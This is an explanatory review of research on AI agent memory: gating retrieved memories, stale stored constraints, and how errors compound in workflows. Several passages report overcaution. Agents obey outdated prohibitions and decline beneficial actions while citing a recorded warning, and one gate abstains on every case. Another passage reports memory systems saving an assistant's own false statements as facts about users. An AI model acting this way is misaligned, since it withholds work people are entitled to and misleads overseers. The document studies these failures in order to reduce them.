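On WebArena, a set of web browser tasks, the memory model's hints raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 27.1% to 43.1%, while retrieving stored hints raised it to only 31.4%. Replacing the forced comparison with ordinary sampling lowered the rate to 38.3%. With ordinary sampling, every attempt often included a hint, because the memory model had first learned always to write one.

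The memory model abstained on about 71% of the easiest tasks and 13% of the hardest. This makes sense for advice, because a hint is unlikely to hurt an agent that would probably fail anyway. It would be a bad pattern for facts, because the agent should be most careful on hard questions, such as a question about an address when the store has only an old record.

The comparison could still be useful for stored facts. A developer could simulate users, some of whom have moved, and run the parcel assistant with and without their old addresses. *Mem-π* doesn't test this. Its memories are undated general experience stored in the model's weights. Wang and colleagues leave tracing a hint to its source for future work.

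### A gate between the memory store and the prompt

Mehmet Iscan's coding agent kept applying old fixes to new problems that only looked similar. For example, a locked database and an out-of-date database structure produced almost the same error messages, but the first required closing a leftover connection and the second running an update script. He therefore built the gate in *Learning When to Remember*, which screens retrieved memories before a coding agent sees them.

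Each memory has three levels. A pattern describes a general type of fault, a variant gives a fix for a particular setting, and an episode records one occurrence and whether the fix worked. When a new error appears, the system retrieves possible matches and calculates 16 inputs for the gate:

| Kind of evidence | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Strength and ambiguity of the match | Best score, second-best score, the gap between them, spread of the scores, number of candidates |
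| Similarity of the fault | Type of failure, named items, commands, file paths, error trace |
| Past results | Rejections in this session, past acceptance rate, past rate of wrong insertions |
| Cost | Delay, length of the memory, space left in the prompt |

The gate has seven actions. Four add memory to the prompt: the best fix, a summary of the top three, only very specific evidence, or a broader set. The other three are to continue without memory, to abstain explicitly because the evidence is unsafe, and to ask for feedback.

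A fix that passes verification earns 2 points and one that the user accepts earns 1. A correct abstention earns 0.5. A wrong insertion loses 4 points and a rejected one loses 1, with small deductions for delay and length. Suppose a memory has a chance p of being right, and count only the rewards for verified fixes, wrong insertions and correct abstentions. Inserting it pays when

2p − 4(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p)

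which means p must be above about 69%. The gate doesn't apply this formula directly. It estimates each action's reward, risk and cost from past feedback, picks the action with the best total, and can override an insertion that looks unsafe. In Iscan's tests, changing the size of the rewards didn't always change what the gate did, so 69% is a guide to the intended caution and may not match the gate's behaviour.

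### What the gate's results show

Iscan replayed 80 recorded events, two runs of 40, and compared the gate with simpler methods. Success meant either a useful insertion or a safe abstention.

| | Success | Wrong insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Always insert the best match | 50.0% | 17.5% |
| Insert only above a fixed threshold | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| A simpler learned method that also penalizes risk | 60.0% | 0.0% |
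| Full gate | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Full gate without its non-inserting actions | – | 17.5% |

Removing abstention and the other non-inserting actions raised wrong insertions from 0% to 17.5%, or 14 of the 80 events. Without those actions, the gate has to insert something every time, so it predictably made as many wrong insertions as the method that always inserts. Iscan treats the increase as the main evidence that abstention makes the gate safe, but it is better evidence of how often the stored memories were unsafe to use than of how well the gate recognizes unsafe ones.

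The full gate's lead over the simpler learned method is two events. Even if the events were independent, zero wrong insertions in 80 events would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. They probably aren't independent, since the test used only 16 memory records. The replay ran no language model and used stored labels to decide whether an insertion would have helped, so it can't show whether the gate leads to better repairs. The gate is fast, with 95% of decisions taking less than about a third of a millisecond.

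In another test, the gate abstained on all 56 cases, although only 32 called for abstention. It therefore held back in the 24 cases where a memory would have been useful. Iscan acknowledges that the gate is too cautious and needs better calibration.

Complete memory systems have a similar trade-off. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational memory that includes images and sound, found no system that both answered and refused reliably. MemoryOS refused more than 88% of unanswerable questions, but it also refused over 61% of answerable ones. An agent using the MiMo-V2.5 model scored 0.732 on answerable questions but refused only 41% of unanswerable ones. The wording of the unanswerable questions contained clues, so systems may refuse fewer such questions in ordinary use.

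### Adapting the gate to facts about a user

The gate's 16 inputs do not include a memory's age. If a fix had worked ten times before a software update, the gate would probably still insert it after the update, even if it no longer worked. New failures would eventually lower the fix's score, but only after the agent had used it wrongly. Iscan leaves ageing and contradictory memories to the part of the system that writes to the store.

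*MemHarness* (2026) detects this kind of change more directly. Its agent compares the current situation with the one in which a memory was formed, adapts the memory if it can, and otherwise relies on its own reasoning. This suits software, where an agent can look up which version is running. A parcel assistant can't look up where the user lives, so it needs indirect evidence from the memory's age, its source and later events.

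A gate can also withhold too much. If it hides the Mill Lane address completely, the reader can only answer that it has no address, and the user has to type it again even if she never moved. A gate for personal facts should also be able to pass the address to the reader with its date and an instruction to confirm it before shipping.

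## Spending a small checking budget: stale constraints in inherited memory

An agent told to confirm an old address can do so with one question, but an agent that inherits hundreds of records can't confirm them all before it acts, so it has to choose which ones to check. Provenance helps only if the agent follows the link to the source. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested which links agents follow when they are limited to two, and what happens when the record they skip is out of date.

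### Six notes and two checks

The agent in the main scenario runs growth experiments for a software company. It inherits six one-line notes, each with a date and a link to an archived source record. A note from day 31 states that a discount brought in customers but hurt renewals, and that the company shouldn't repeat it. A record from day 68 withdraws this conclusion because the fall in renewals was an analysis error. It also approves discounts as a response to price competition, but nobody updated the note.

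Nakayashiki prints one episode in full, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent:

1. On day 76, Haiku learned that a competitor had launched with low prices and that fewer new users were finishing onboarding. It could name two notes to check. It chose the ones on onboarding and in-app messages, and planned to send messages. One of its reasons was that a discount would be riskier, since the discount note reported a fall in renewals. It relied on that note without checking it.
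2. The archive returned two source records. Whenever a newer record exists, the archive includes it, so one check is enough to discover the withdrawal.
3. On day 79, the competitor cut its prices again and Haiku had to decide, with no checks left.

The two records Haiku asked for don't mention discounts, but in this episode the experiment replaced the record on messages with the one on discounts. Haiku read the withdrawal and chose a small trial of the discount.

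A decision counts as correct if it matches the current record, which means choosing the discount when the prohibition is stale and any other action when it still holds. This is a narrow test, because an agent can read that the prohibition was withdrawn and still have a good reason to prefer another action. That happened in only a few episodes of the main scenario.

### Where the checks went

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked the discount note in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in a second run with new wording. Two random picks would have reached it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the note's warning with neutral text, the figures rose to 66.9% and 72.9%. A note that already states its drawback may seem to need no further investigation.

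When the prohibition was stale, the agents followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in both the second run and a third run about purchasing. They almost always decided correctly once they had read the newer record. Over four runs, agents that had checked the note were right in 142 of 145 episodes, and those that hadn't were right in 4 of 455. In STALE, by contrast, memory systems often retrieved the new evidence and still answered wrongly, but that evidence only implied a change, while the newer record here states it outright.

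A follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), gives a likely reason for the agents' choices. It used the same six notes with a single check. The prompt described a discount plan and an onboarding plan, and one letter indicated which was active. Agents checked the discount note in 88% of episodes when the discount plan was active and in 10% when the onboarding plan was. They mostly checked the evidence for what they already intended to do. That can catch a bad plan, but it is unlikely to reveal that a rejected option has become a good one.

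### Redirecting one check

Nakayashiki measured how much the choice of checks matters by replacing one of the agent's two records with the record on discounts. In the first run, this raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150. The table shows the same comparison in later runs, each with a stale prohibition.

| | Agent chooses both checks | One check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
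| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario, as first run | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Purchasing scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Conditions run in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The redirection is a diagnostic, not a method developers could use. Nakayashiki had written the scenario and knew which note was stale, so the experiment could be set up to pick the right record. A working agent doesn't have that information, and if it did, it could correct the note. The comparison shows that two checks were enough to prevent most of the errors.

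The agent also received the redirected record first and without asking for it, which might have made the record more persuasive. To test this, the run with mixed order included a control condition that inserted a random record about something else. Agents made 35 correct decisions with the random record, 24 when they chose both checks, and 145 with the discount record. When the prohibition still held, redirecting a check made almost no difference, because agents already got 149 of 150 decisions right in the first run.

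The purchasing scenario had a flaw. A note warned against relying on a cheap supplier for a critical production line, and a newer record withdrew the warning. But in the prompt, the agent's current contract ended in three days, while the supplier's record listed six weeks for onboarding, so an agent could sensibly refuse to switch even after reading that the supplier had become reliable. In 17 of the 20 redirected episodes where the agent didn't switch, it cited the deadline. Nakayashiki kept the original result and reran the scenario with 11 days left and a monthly extension available. Correct decisions in the redirected condition rose from 130 to 146.

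The benefit for each model depended mainly on how often it skipped the stale note. Among the ten other models, Grok 4.6 skipped it in 12% of episodes, while gpt-oss-120b skipped it in every episode. A single model's rate can also change. Claude Sonnet 5 skipped the discount note in 24% of episodes in the first run and 64% in the run with mixed order. Nakayashiki couldn't tell whether this was because Anthropic had changed the model in between or because the notes were in a different order. Developers should therefore repeat such a test from time to time.

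### From one check to four

Nakayashiki also varied the number of checks in the discount scenario:

| Checks allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents checked the discount note | 5.3% | 17.0% | 41.7% | 88.7% |
| Random choice would reach it | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Gain in correct decisions from redirection, in points | – | 76.7 | 54.0 | 10.7 |

With four checks, agents reached the discount note more often than random choice would. They seem to have given it a low priority rather than avoided it. For a store this small, the easiest fix is to allow more checks. An agent with 600 notes would need 400 checks to cover the same share of its store, so it needs a better way to choose which notes to check.

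### A freshness cue and a one-sentence rule

To show agents which sources had changed, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every note. Three of the six sources had newer records, but only the one on discounts withdrew anything. Agents checked the discount note in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and 19.3% without them. This difference could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show whether the dates slightly hurt, slightly help, or have no effect. With the dates, agents did check a note about simpler signup more often, but its newer record only confirmed it.

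The prompt may have weakened the cue, because agents were told that the archive would return the original record for each note. An agent that took this literally had no reason to expect the newer record. A date also shows only that something changed, but an agent with two checks needs to know which change could affect its decision.

A one-sentence rule that told agents to prefer notes stating a limit or prohibition on an action they could take worked much better. The rule didn't identify the stale note, and Nakayashiki tested it in a store where three notes stated limits. A control rule told agents to prefer the oldest notes.

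| | Reached the stale note with one check | Reached it with two checks | Correct decisions with two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.3% | 10.0% | 16 of 150 |
| Dates only | 2.7% | – | – |
| Prefer the oldest notes | 0.3% | – | – |
| Prefer notes that state a limit | 43.7% | 99.7% | 150 of 150 |

The result with one check better measures how well the rule distinguishes stale limits from current ones. A random pick among the three limits would find the stale one 33% of the time, so 43.7% is a modest improvement, and two of the six models did worse than 33%. With two checks, agents nearly always chose the limits on discounts and onboarding and ignored the one on referral rewards. The perfect score therefore depends on the stale limit being one of the two they chose.

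In this store, the stale limit also blocked the most tempting action. If a store held 50 relevant prohibitions, one of them stale, two random checks would find the stale one 4% of the time. A developer could combine the rule with dates, so that the agent first checks limits whose sources have newer records. With one check, this combination reached the stale limit in 98.7% of episodes, but only one limit had a source with newer records, so the test is weak evidence about larger stores. A system that has those dates could also flag the affected limits before any agent reads them.

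### Small changes to the rule

The follow-up study suggests that some models may not obey such a rule. Six models with a single check available used it on the discount note 56.2% of the time when simply told to verify that note, identified by its number. They did so 91.2% of the time when the instruction described the kind of record to check, one that could invalidate a direction the agent wasn't planning to take. On nine other models, the difference between the two instructions was small enough to be due to chance.

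Claude Opus 5 followed the description in all 40 episodes. When Nakayashiki added the note's number after the description, the model checked the note in only 2 of 40. In a later test, adding a line saying that the operator had set the instruction raised the number of times the model checked the note from 1 to 25 out of 25. The GPT-5.6 models followed all three forms of the instruction.

The effect on decisions also varied. When the prohibition was stale, the description raised Opus 5's correct decisions from 0% to 100% but lowered Claude Fable 5.1's by 32 percentage points. Fable 5.1 checked the discount note in 12 of 25 episodes without the description and in only 2 of 25 with it. The description differs from the successful one-sentence rule, which Nakayashiki didn't test on Fable 5.1. A developer would have to test the exact wording on the exact model, and measure decisions as well as checks.

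### When is a check worth its cost?

A rule about limits also doesn't account for what is at stake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that the need for a check depends on the action as well as the memory. In their example, an agent can use a 60-day-old shipping address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does.

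Made-up costs for the parcel assistant illustrate this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Mill Lane address is wrong. Holding the parcel costs 5, and a check that is right 90% of the time costs 1. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, depending on how much a lost parcel would cost.

| | Loss of 4 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send without checking | 1.2 | 15 | 60 |
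| Check, then send or hold | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Hold without checking | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The assistant should send the cheap parcel without checking. Even if a check suggested that the address was wrong, the expected loss from sending would be about 3.2, less than the cost of holding it. The assistant should check the address for the parcel worth 50. For the parcel worth 200, even a check that supported the address would leave a 4.5% chance that it was wrong and an expected loss of 9.1. The assistant would hold that parcel whatever the result, so it should abstain without paying for a check. If the check were perfectly reliable and cost the same, it should check that parcel too.

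Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, which identifies the remembered facts an agent's proposed action depends on and checks those that would matter if they were wrong. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. It let every safe action through, so the saving didn't come from unnecessary abstention. It approved no harmful actions by the benchmark's main measure, but harm was 7.0% by a separate raw measure.

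AMV-Guard probably wouldn't have helped the agents in Nakayashiki's scenario. It checks the facts behind the action an agent proposes, and in-app messages are safe to send whether or not the discount note is stale. The stale note had already ruled out a better action.

### How often do stored limits go stale?

The practical importance of the result depends on how often this happens in deployed memory stores, which Nakayashiki does not estimate. Using the first run's figures, if 1 in 20 such prohibitions were stale, agents that choose their own checks would be right about 95.5% of the time overall, and redirecting one check would raise that to 99.8%. Trusting a stated limit is therefore reasonable when limits rarely change, but not when they change often.

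The evidence also comes from two invented companies with six notes each, and only the discount scenario has the wider set of tests. Nakayashiki is the sole author and ran all the replications. JETRO's *How Glasp helps users visualize their knowledge* (2024) describes Nakayashiki as a co-founder of Glasp, a start-up whose product saves and shares web highlights. For the later experiments, Nakayashiki publicly deposited the plans before collecting the main data and used code to score every decision. Those precautions make selective reporting less likely, but real stores may still differ from the invented ones.

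### Abstaining requires a reason to doubt

An agent won't answer "I don't know" because of a stored record it doesn't doubt. The discount note was clear and nothing in the prompt contradicted it, so a score for the agent's confidence that it had read the note correctly would have been high. The resulting error is over-abstention, since the archive held evidence that supported the action. But it looks like caution, because the agent declines a risky-looking action and cites a recorded warning. A manager who reads the decision therefore has little reason to question it, and the agent may carry the rejection into later work.

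Models can often recognize that a record needs checking when someone asks about it directly. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, gave four models one piece of remembered information and a new situation at a time, and asked them to choose among four ways to handle it. In one item, the agent wanted to rely on a restaurant's opening hours a month later. The models chose "verify" for 67% to 100% of the 18 items that called for it, depending on the model and prompt. When they had to select a tool instead, the range was 6% to 78%. The prompts for the two tests differed in other ways, so the need to choose a tool may not explain the whole drop.

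Before an agent commits to a decision, a developer could have it list each stored limit that ruled out an option and state whether it had checked the source. In Nakayashiki's scenario, the agent might report: "I ruled out a discount because of a note from day 31, and I haven't checked whether that still applies." This wouldn't use up a check, and a manager who knew about the newer analysis could correct the agent before it acted. None of these studies tests such a report. A long list of unchecked limits would soon become as easy to ignore as the notes themselves, so the agent should include only limits that could change the decision.

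## How one stale answer spreads through a workflow

Nakayashiki's experiments end with a single decision. In a workflow, however, each step uses the results of earlier ones, so a stale fact can enter several documents before anyone notices.

Suppose a company's agent stored a supplier's price of 4.00 per metal bracket in January. The supplier raised the price to 4.60 in June. In September, a customer asks for 1,000 brackets, which the company sells at cost plus 20%.

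| | Using the stored price | Using the current price |
|---|---|---|
| Quote to the customer | 4,800 | 5,520 |
| Budget for buying the brackets | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| Order to the supplier | 1,000 at 4.00 | 1,000 at 4.60 |
| Profit in the saved summary | 800 | 920 |

If the customer accepts the quote of 4,800 and the supplier charges 4.60, the company makes 200 instead of 800. The agent's only mistake was to treat the January price as current. It did every later calculation correctly.

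### Why nobody notices the old price

The stored record has a date and a source, the supplier's January price list. The quote needs only a number, so the agent copies 4.00 and leaves out the date and source. Anyone who reads the quote can't tell how old the price is.

The next step uses that price to set aside money for the order, with no instruction to check what brackets cost now. A model that would check an eight-month-old price in a dated record has less reason to check the same price in this morning's quote.

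A consistency check won't catch the stale price either. If a second agent compares the quote, the budget and the order, it will find 4.00 in all three. It would catch a typing error such as 40.00 in one document, but to catch the stale price it needs evidence from outside the stored record, such as the supplier's current price list.

Finally, the agent saves a summary: "September: ordered 1,000 brackets at 4.00." The old price now has a new date. A rule that flags prices older than six months will miss it, and code that always picks the newest record will select it even over a record of the June increase. If the agent saves such a summary after every order, the price will never look old.

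### Ten facts with a 5% chance of being stale

Even a low rate of stale facts can spoil many long runs. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a run has ten steps, each step uses a different stored fact, and each fact has a 5% chance of being stale, independently of the others. The share of runs with at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

Now add a check at every step that flags 80% of stale facts and 5% of current ones. Any flag stops the run. A run finishes right only if all ten facts are current and the check flags none of them:

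(0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰ = 35.8%

A run finishes, right or wrong, if every fact is either current and not flagged or stale and missed:

(0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20)¹⁰ = 40.0%

With the check, 60.0% of runs stop and 40.0% finish, including 4.2% that finish wrong. That is about a tenth of the former number of wrong runs, but it is still 10.4% of finished runs. A manager who assumes that a finished run has passed every check will be misled about one time in ten.

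False alarms cause 54% of the stops. At each step, there is a 4.0% chance that the check flags a stale fact and a 4.75% chance that it flags a current one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of runs that finish right from 35.8% to 54.1%. It would also raise the share that finish wrong from 4.2% to 6.0%, because more runs would reach the end.

When a fact is flagged, the agent could ask someone about it and then continue instead of abandoning the run. If the reply is always correct, only the stale facts that the check misses can cause errors, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of runs finish correctly. The last column of the table gives the score when a correct run adds 1 point, a wrong run subtracts 3, and each stop or question subtracts 0.4.

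| | Right | Wrong | Stopped | Score per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% | about −61 |
| Stop at a flag | 35.8% | 4.2% | 60.0% | about −1 |
| Ask at a flag and continue | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0% | about 27 |

Agents that ask a question get more runs wrong than agents that stop, but they also complete far more runs correctly, and they ask an average of about 0.9 questions per run. Stopping is better when an error would be extremely harmful or nobody can answer the question.

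### When all ten steps use the same fact

The 40.1% figure holds only if the facts are independent. If all ten steps use the same bracket price, which has a 5% chance of being stale, only 5% of runs contain an error, but every step in those runs is wrong. The average is 0.5 wrong steps per run in both cases, so sharing a fact concentrates the errors in fewer runs.

Different facts can also go stale together. If the supplier replaces its whole price list in June, ten stored prices may become outdated on the same day. An estimate that assumes each price goes stale independently would overstate how often a run goes wrong and understate how bad the worst runs are.

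Repeated checks can share a weakness. If ten independent checks each miss a stale fact 20% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten compare the price with the same old records, they will probably reach the same conclusion, and the chance stays close to 20%. When every step depends on one price, checking it once against the supplier's current list is better than checking it ten times against the agent's own files.

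### Errors that begin when the system saves a fact

A stored fact may already be wrong before any workflow uses it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how a summary can reduce "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", which loses the severity. One of its tests uses facts with conditions, such as a man who draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A system that drops the condition will answer that he draws maps at any time. A price "for orders placed before June" could lose its condition in the same way.

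Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems and found that using a stronger language model or retrieving more memories improved results little, and in several cases made them worse. This makes sense for lost conditions, because a stronger model can't recover a condition that the summary left out.

Most benchmarks test only the final answer, so they don't show whether a system failed to save a fact, failed to update it or misread it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each stage separately. It uses chat histories for 20 invented users, with nearly 15,000 facts to remember and 3,467 questions. The table gives results for the shorter of two versions, in which each history averages about 160,000 tokens. Zep has no figure for saving facts because it didn't provide the interface needed to measure this.

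| | Facts saved | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers right | Answers wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Zep | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

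The systems rarely made a wrong update, but they missed many that they should have made. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to the earlier stage of saving facts, because a system that never saved the old value can't properly process a change to it. The system that saved the most facts also gave the most correct answers, and the one that saved the fewest gave the fewest.

This pattern suggests that errors pass from one stage to the next, but it comes from comparing whole systems, not from tracing individual errors. The link is also inconsistent, since Supermemory made fewer correct updates than Mem0 but answered slightly more questions correctly. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

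The longer version of the test adds irrelevant chats until each history reaches about a million tokens. In that version, Mem0 saved 3.2% of the facts, down from 42.9%. This made it much less useful, as it left 54.6% of questions unanswered, up from 27.8%, but its wrong answers fell slightly, from 19.2% to 17.3%. In a workflow, an unanswered question is usually visible at once, while a wrong answer can pass to the next step.

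### The assistant's own statements as facts

HaluMem also tests whether a system saves the assistant's mistakes as facts about the user. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system saves Mark as a friend.

Chen and colleagues planted false statements like this in the assistant's side of the conversations, and the user neither confirmed nor denied them. MemOS ignored only 44.9% of them in the shorter version and 28.9% in the longer one. Memobase ignored 80.8% in the shorter version, but it also saved few true facts.

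This is direct evidence that write-back can turn an assistant's error into a stored fact. The simplest protection is to record who made each statement and keep the assistant's unconfirmed statements separate from the user's. Neither the September summary nor the parcel assistant's own shipping note confirms the stored fact it repeats.

### An old map of a frozen lake

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, August 2026) tests what happens when an agent acts on outdated records step after step. The agent played FrozenLake, a game in which it crosses a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. Its memory had one note for each of the 64 squares, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Sun and Zhang then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice without updating the notes.

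At every step, the agent also received a complete and correct view of the current grid, so a stale note contradicted what the agent could already see but never hid a hole.

In 1,800 detection runs, six models judged which notes were stale. The runs covered 50 starting grids, three patterns of change, and both text and image versions of the current grid. The score was F1 (maximum 1), which combines the share of flagged notes that were stale with the share of stale notes the model flagged. Four of the six models averaged above 0.88 when the grid was text. Scores on image grids ranged from 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus to 0.067 for GLM-5.1.

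GLM-5.1 reported complete confidence in all 6,400 image judgments the researchers analysed. When a note listed a square as safe, the model flagged it about as often if the square was still safe (5.0%) as if it had become a hole (4.5%). Withholding low-confidence judgments would have caught none of these errors.

Four of the models then played 12,000 episodes with the text version. They played with no memory, with every note, with notes that the model had checked once in a single pass, or with notes that it had checked in batches of ten. Notes that the model flagged as stale were absent from the prompt in the last two conditions. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, fell into a hole or used up its 50 moves. These are the results when 12 to 16 changes occurred close together before the game began, with the share that reached the goal first and the share that died second:

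| | No memory | All notes | One check | Check in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8% / 28.0% | 14.4% / 74.4% | 16.0% / 66.0% | 32.8% / 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% / 30.0% | 40.4% / 49.6% | 48.8% / 34.8% | 49.6% / 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0% / 8.0% | 80.0% / 12.0% | 78.0% / 10.0% | 82.0% / 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2% / 1.6% | 74.8% / 21.6% | 83.2% / 10.0% | 83.2% / 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with the old notes as with no notes at all. Its fatal episodes lasted 8.5 moves on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which is consistent with the notes leading it straight into new holes. In one printed episode, it followed a note marking (5,4) as safe and died there on its ninth move. After the batch check removed that note, it went around the hole and reached the goal in 26 moves. With no notes, it used up its 50 moves and was still two moves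 from the goal.

Removing stale notes helped GPT-4o a great deal and Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat. It made little difference to Qwen3.6-Plus, which the old notes had barely harmed. GLM-5.1's results need caution. Its success rates are identical to three decimal places in three of the four conditions, for all three patterns of change, which would be very unlikely by chance over 250 episodes each.

When Sun and Zhang gave GPT-4o perfect labels for the stale notes, its success rate changed by no more than two percentage points. They conclude that the remaining problem is choosing moves. They also report that, with the batch check, every death on a changed square came in a run with an F1 above 0.9. This is weaker evidence than the test with perfect labels, because a run can score above 0.9 and still miss the stale note that led to the death.

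In this setting, the agent could discard its notes without losing anything, because its current view already contained any useful information in them. All four models died least often without notes. A purchasing agent doesn't have the supplier's current price in view, so it can't simply ignore its records. But if it can look up the current price, the FrozenLake results are a good reason to remove the old one from the prompt before the agent decides.

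### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When an agent copies a stale price, it carries an existing error forward. Earlier errors can also make a model more likely to make new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect self-conditioning.

They begin with the same kind of arithmetic as the ten-step illustration. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and no error ever gets corrected, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about

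H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance of an error-free run drops below half at step 14 if each step is 95% accurate, and at step 69 if each step is 99% accurate. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore make much longer workflows possible.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a list in the prompt and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered directly.

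To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Their measure counted an addition as correct even if it started from a wrong total, so the drop reflects new mistakes and not just old ones carried forward. Much larger models were nearly perfect with an error-free history but also got worse as the errors increased.

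Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025. But reasoning doesn't help if the model rereads the record and finds the old bracket price of 4.00 again.

Suppose self-conditioning doubles the chance of an error at each step after a run's first error, from 5% to 10%. Over ten steps, the average number of errors per run rises only from 0.50 to about 0.60. The share of runs with at least one error stays at 40.1%, because the effect starts only after the first error.

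The researchers also looked for the effect in failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like it appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which tests shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates from reading descriptions of failures. The sample contained no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recovered.

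### Context that another agent wrote

In some workflows, one agent writes notes and another continues the work. The second agent may not know how the first one reached its conclusions. Argha, an engineer at Arcade.dev, which makes tools for AI agents, describes sessions in which one agent declared a task done based on another's partial progress, and in which agents overwrote each other's entries.

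Warning agents about stored context may help. The abstract of Argha's conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, reports that Arcade.dev added a notice telling agents that the stored context was written by another agent and might be stale. The notice reduced "one class of context contamination" from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled testing.

The abstract doesn't define contamination or name the models, the tasks or the number of trials. Both percentages are close to ninths (8/9 and 3/9), so there may have been as few as nine trials, though there could have been many more. An article by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) repeats the figures without adding details of the test, so it isn't independent confirmation. The result is a reason to try a warning, but it doesn't show how much one would help in another system.

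Even at face value, one in three is a high rate. AAIF calls the result "a terrible security boundary". Argha also proposes measures that work even if the agent ignores a warning. One is to save a fingerprint of the files a note describes, so that software can detect when they have changed. For the bracket price, software could store the version of the supplier's price list and compare it with the current version before each quote.

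Ignoring other agents' notes altogether would be expensive. In a demonstration that Argha describes, a coding agent needed 30 turns and $1.31 to answer a question about an unfamiliar project. With notes from an earlier agent, it needed 5 turns and $0.16. This is a vendor's own example, and a stale note could easily cost more than the $1.15 saved.

### Recovering from an error

The simple formula for compounding errors is pessimistic because it assumes no mistake is ever corrected. The supplier's ordering system might reject an order at 4.00, for example, and the agent could then update the price and revise the budget. If such feedback corrected 60% of stale facts before they caused harm, the share of ten-step runs that end wrong would fall from 40.1% to 18.3%, even without any other check.

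Feedback has to arrive in time to prevent the loss. If the supplier rejects the order after the customer has accepted the quote, the agent can correct the budget, but the company still loses 600 of its expected profit. In FrozenLake, the feedback for stepping into a hole is the end of the game. An agent may also fail to record the feedback it receives, and then the next quote will start from 4.00 again.

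Asking a model to recheck its own work is a poor substitute for outside feedback. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while verifying.

Every stop also takes someone's time. In the ten-step illustration, 60 out of 100 runs stop. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, that is ten hours of work, more than five of them on facts that were current. After that many false alarms, people may start approving everything without looking, which would make the check of little use.

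### Where a check is worth most

A developer can avoid many of these stops by having the agent check only at certain points. A stale price in the budget does little harm by itself because the budget is easy to revise, but the company may have to honour the quote once the customer accepts it. The agent should therefore confirm the price before it sends the quote. If it waits until it places the order with the supplier, it may be too late to charge the customer more.

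Suppose there is a 5% chance that the price is stale, and quoting a stale price loses 600. A check that catches 80% of stale prices then saves an average of 24 per quote. If the agent would otherwise store the price and reuse it in five more quotes of the same size, the check saves an average of 144 across all six. Looking up a price probably costs much less than either amount.

How the agent saves the result also matters, because later runs will rely on it. The agent doesn't always need another lookup. If nobody has confirmed the price, it can write "quoted at 4.00, from the January price list, not confirmed since" and keep the January date. If the supplier's invoice shows 4.60, the agent should save that price with the invoice as its source and mark the old one as superseded.

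The summary should also link the price to the quote, the budget and the order that used it, much as PACMI links memories to the decisions that used them. Without those links, the agent might later fix the price record but leave a customer with a quote based on the old price.
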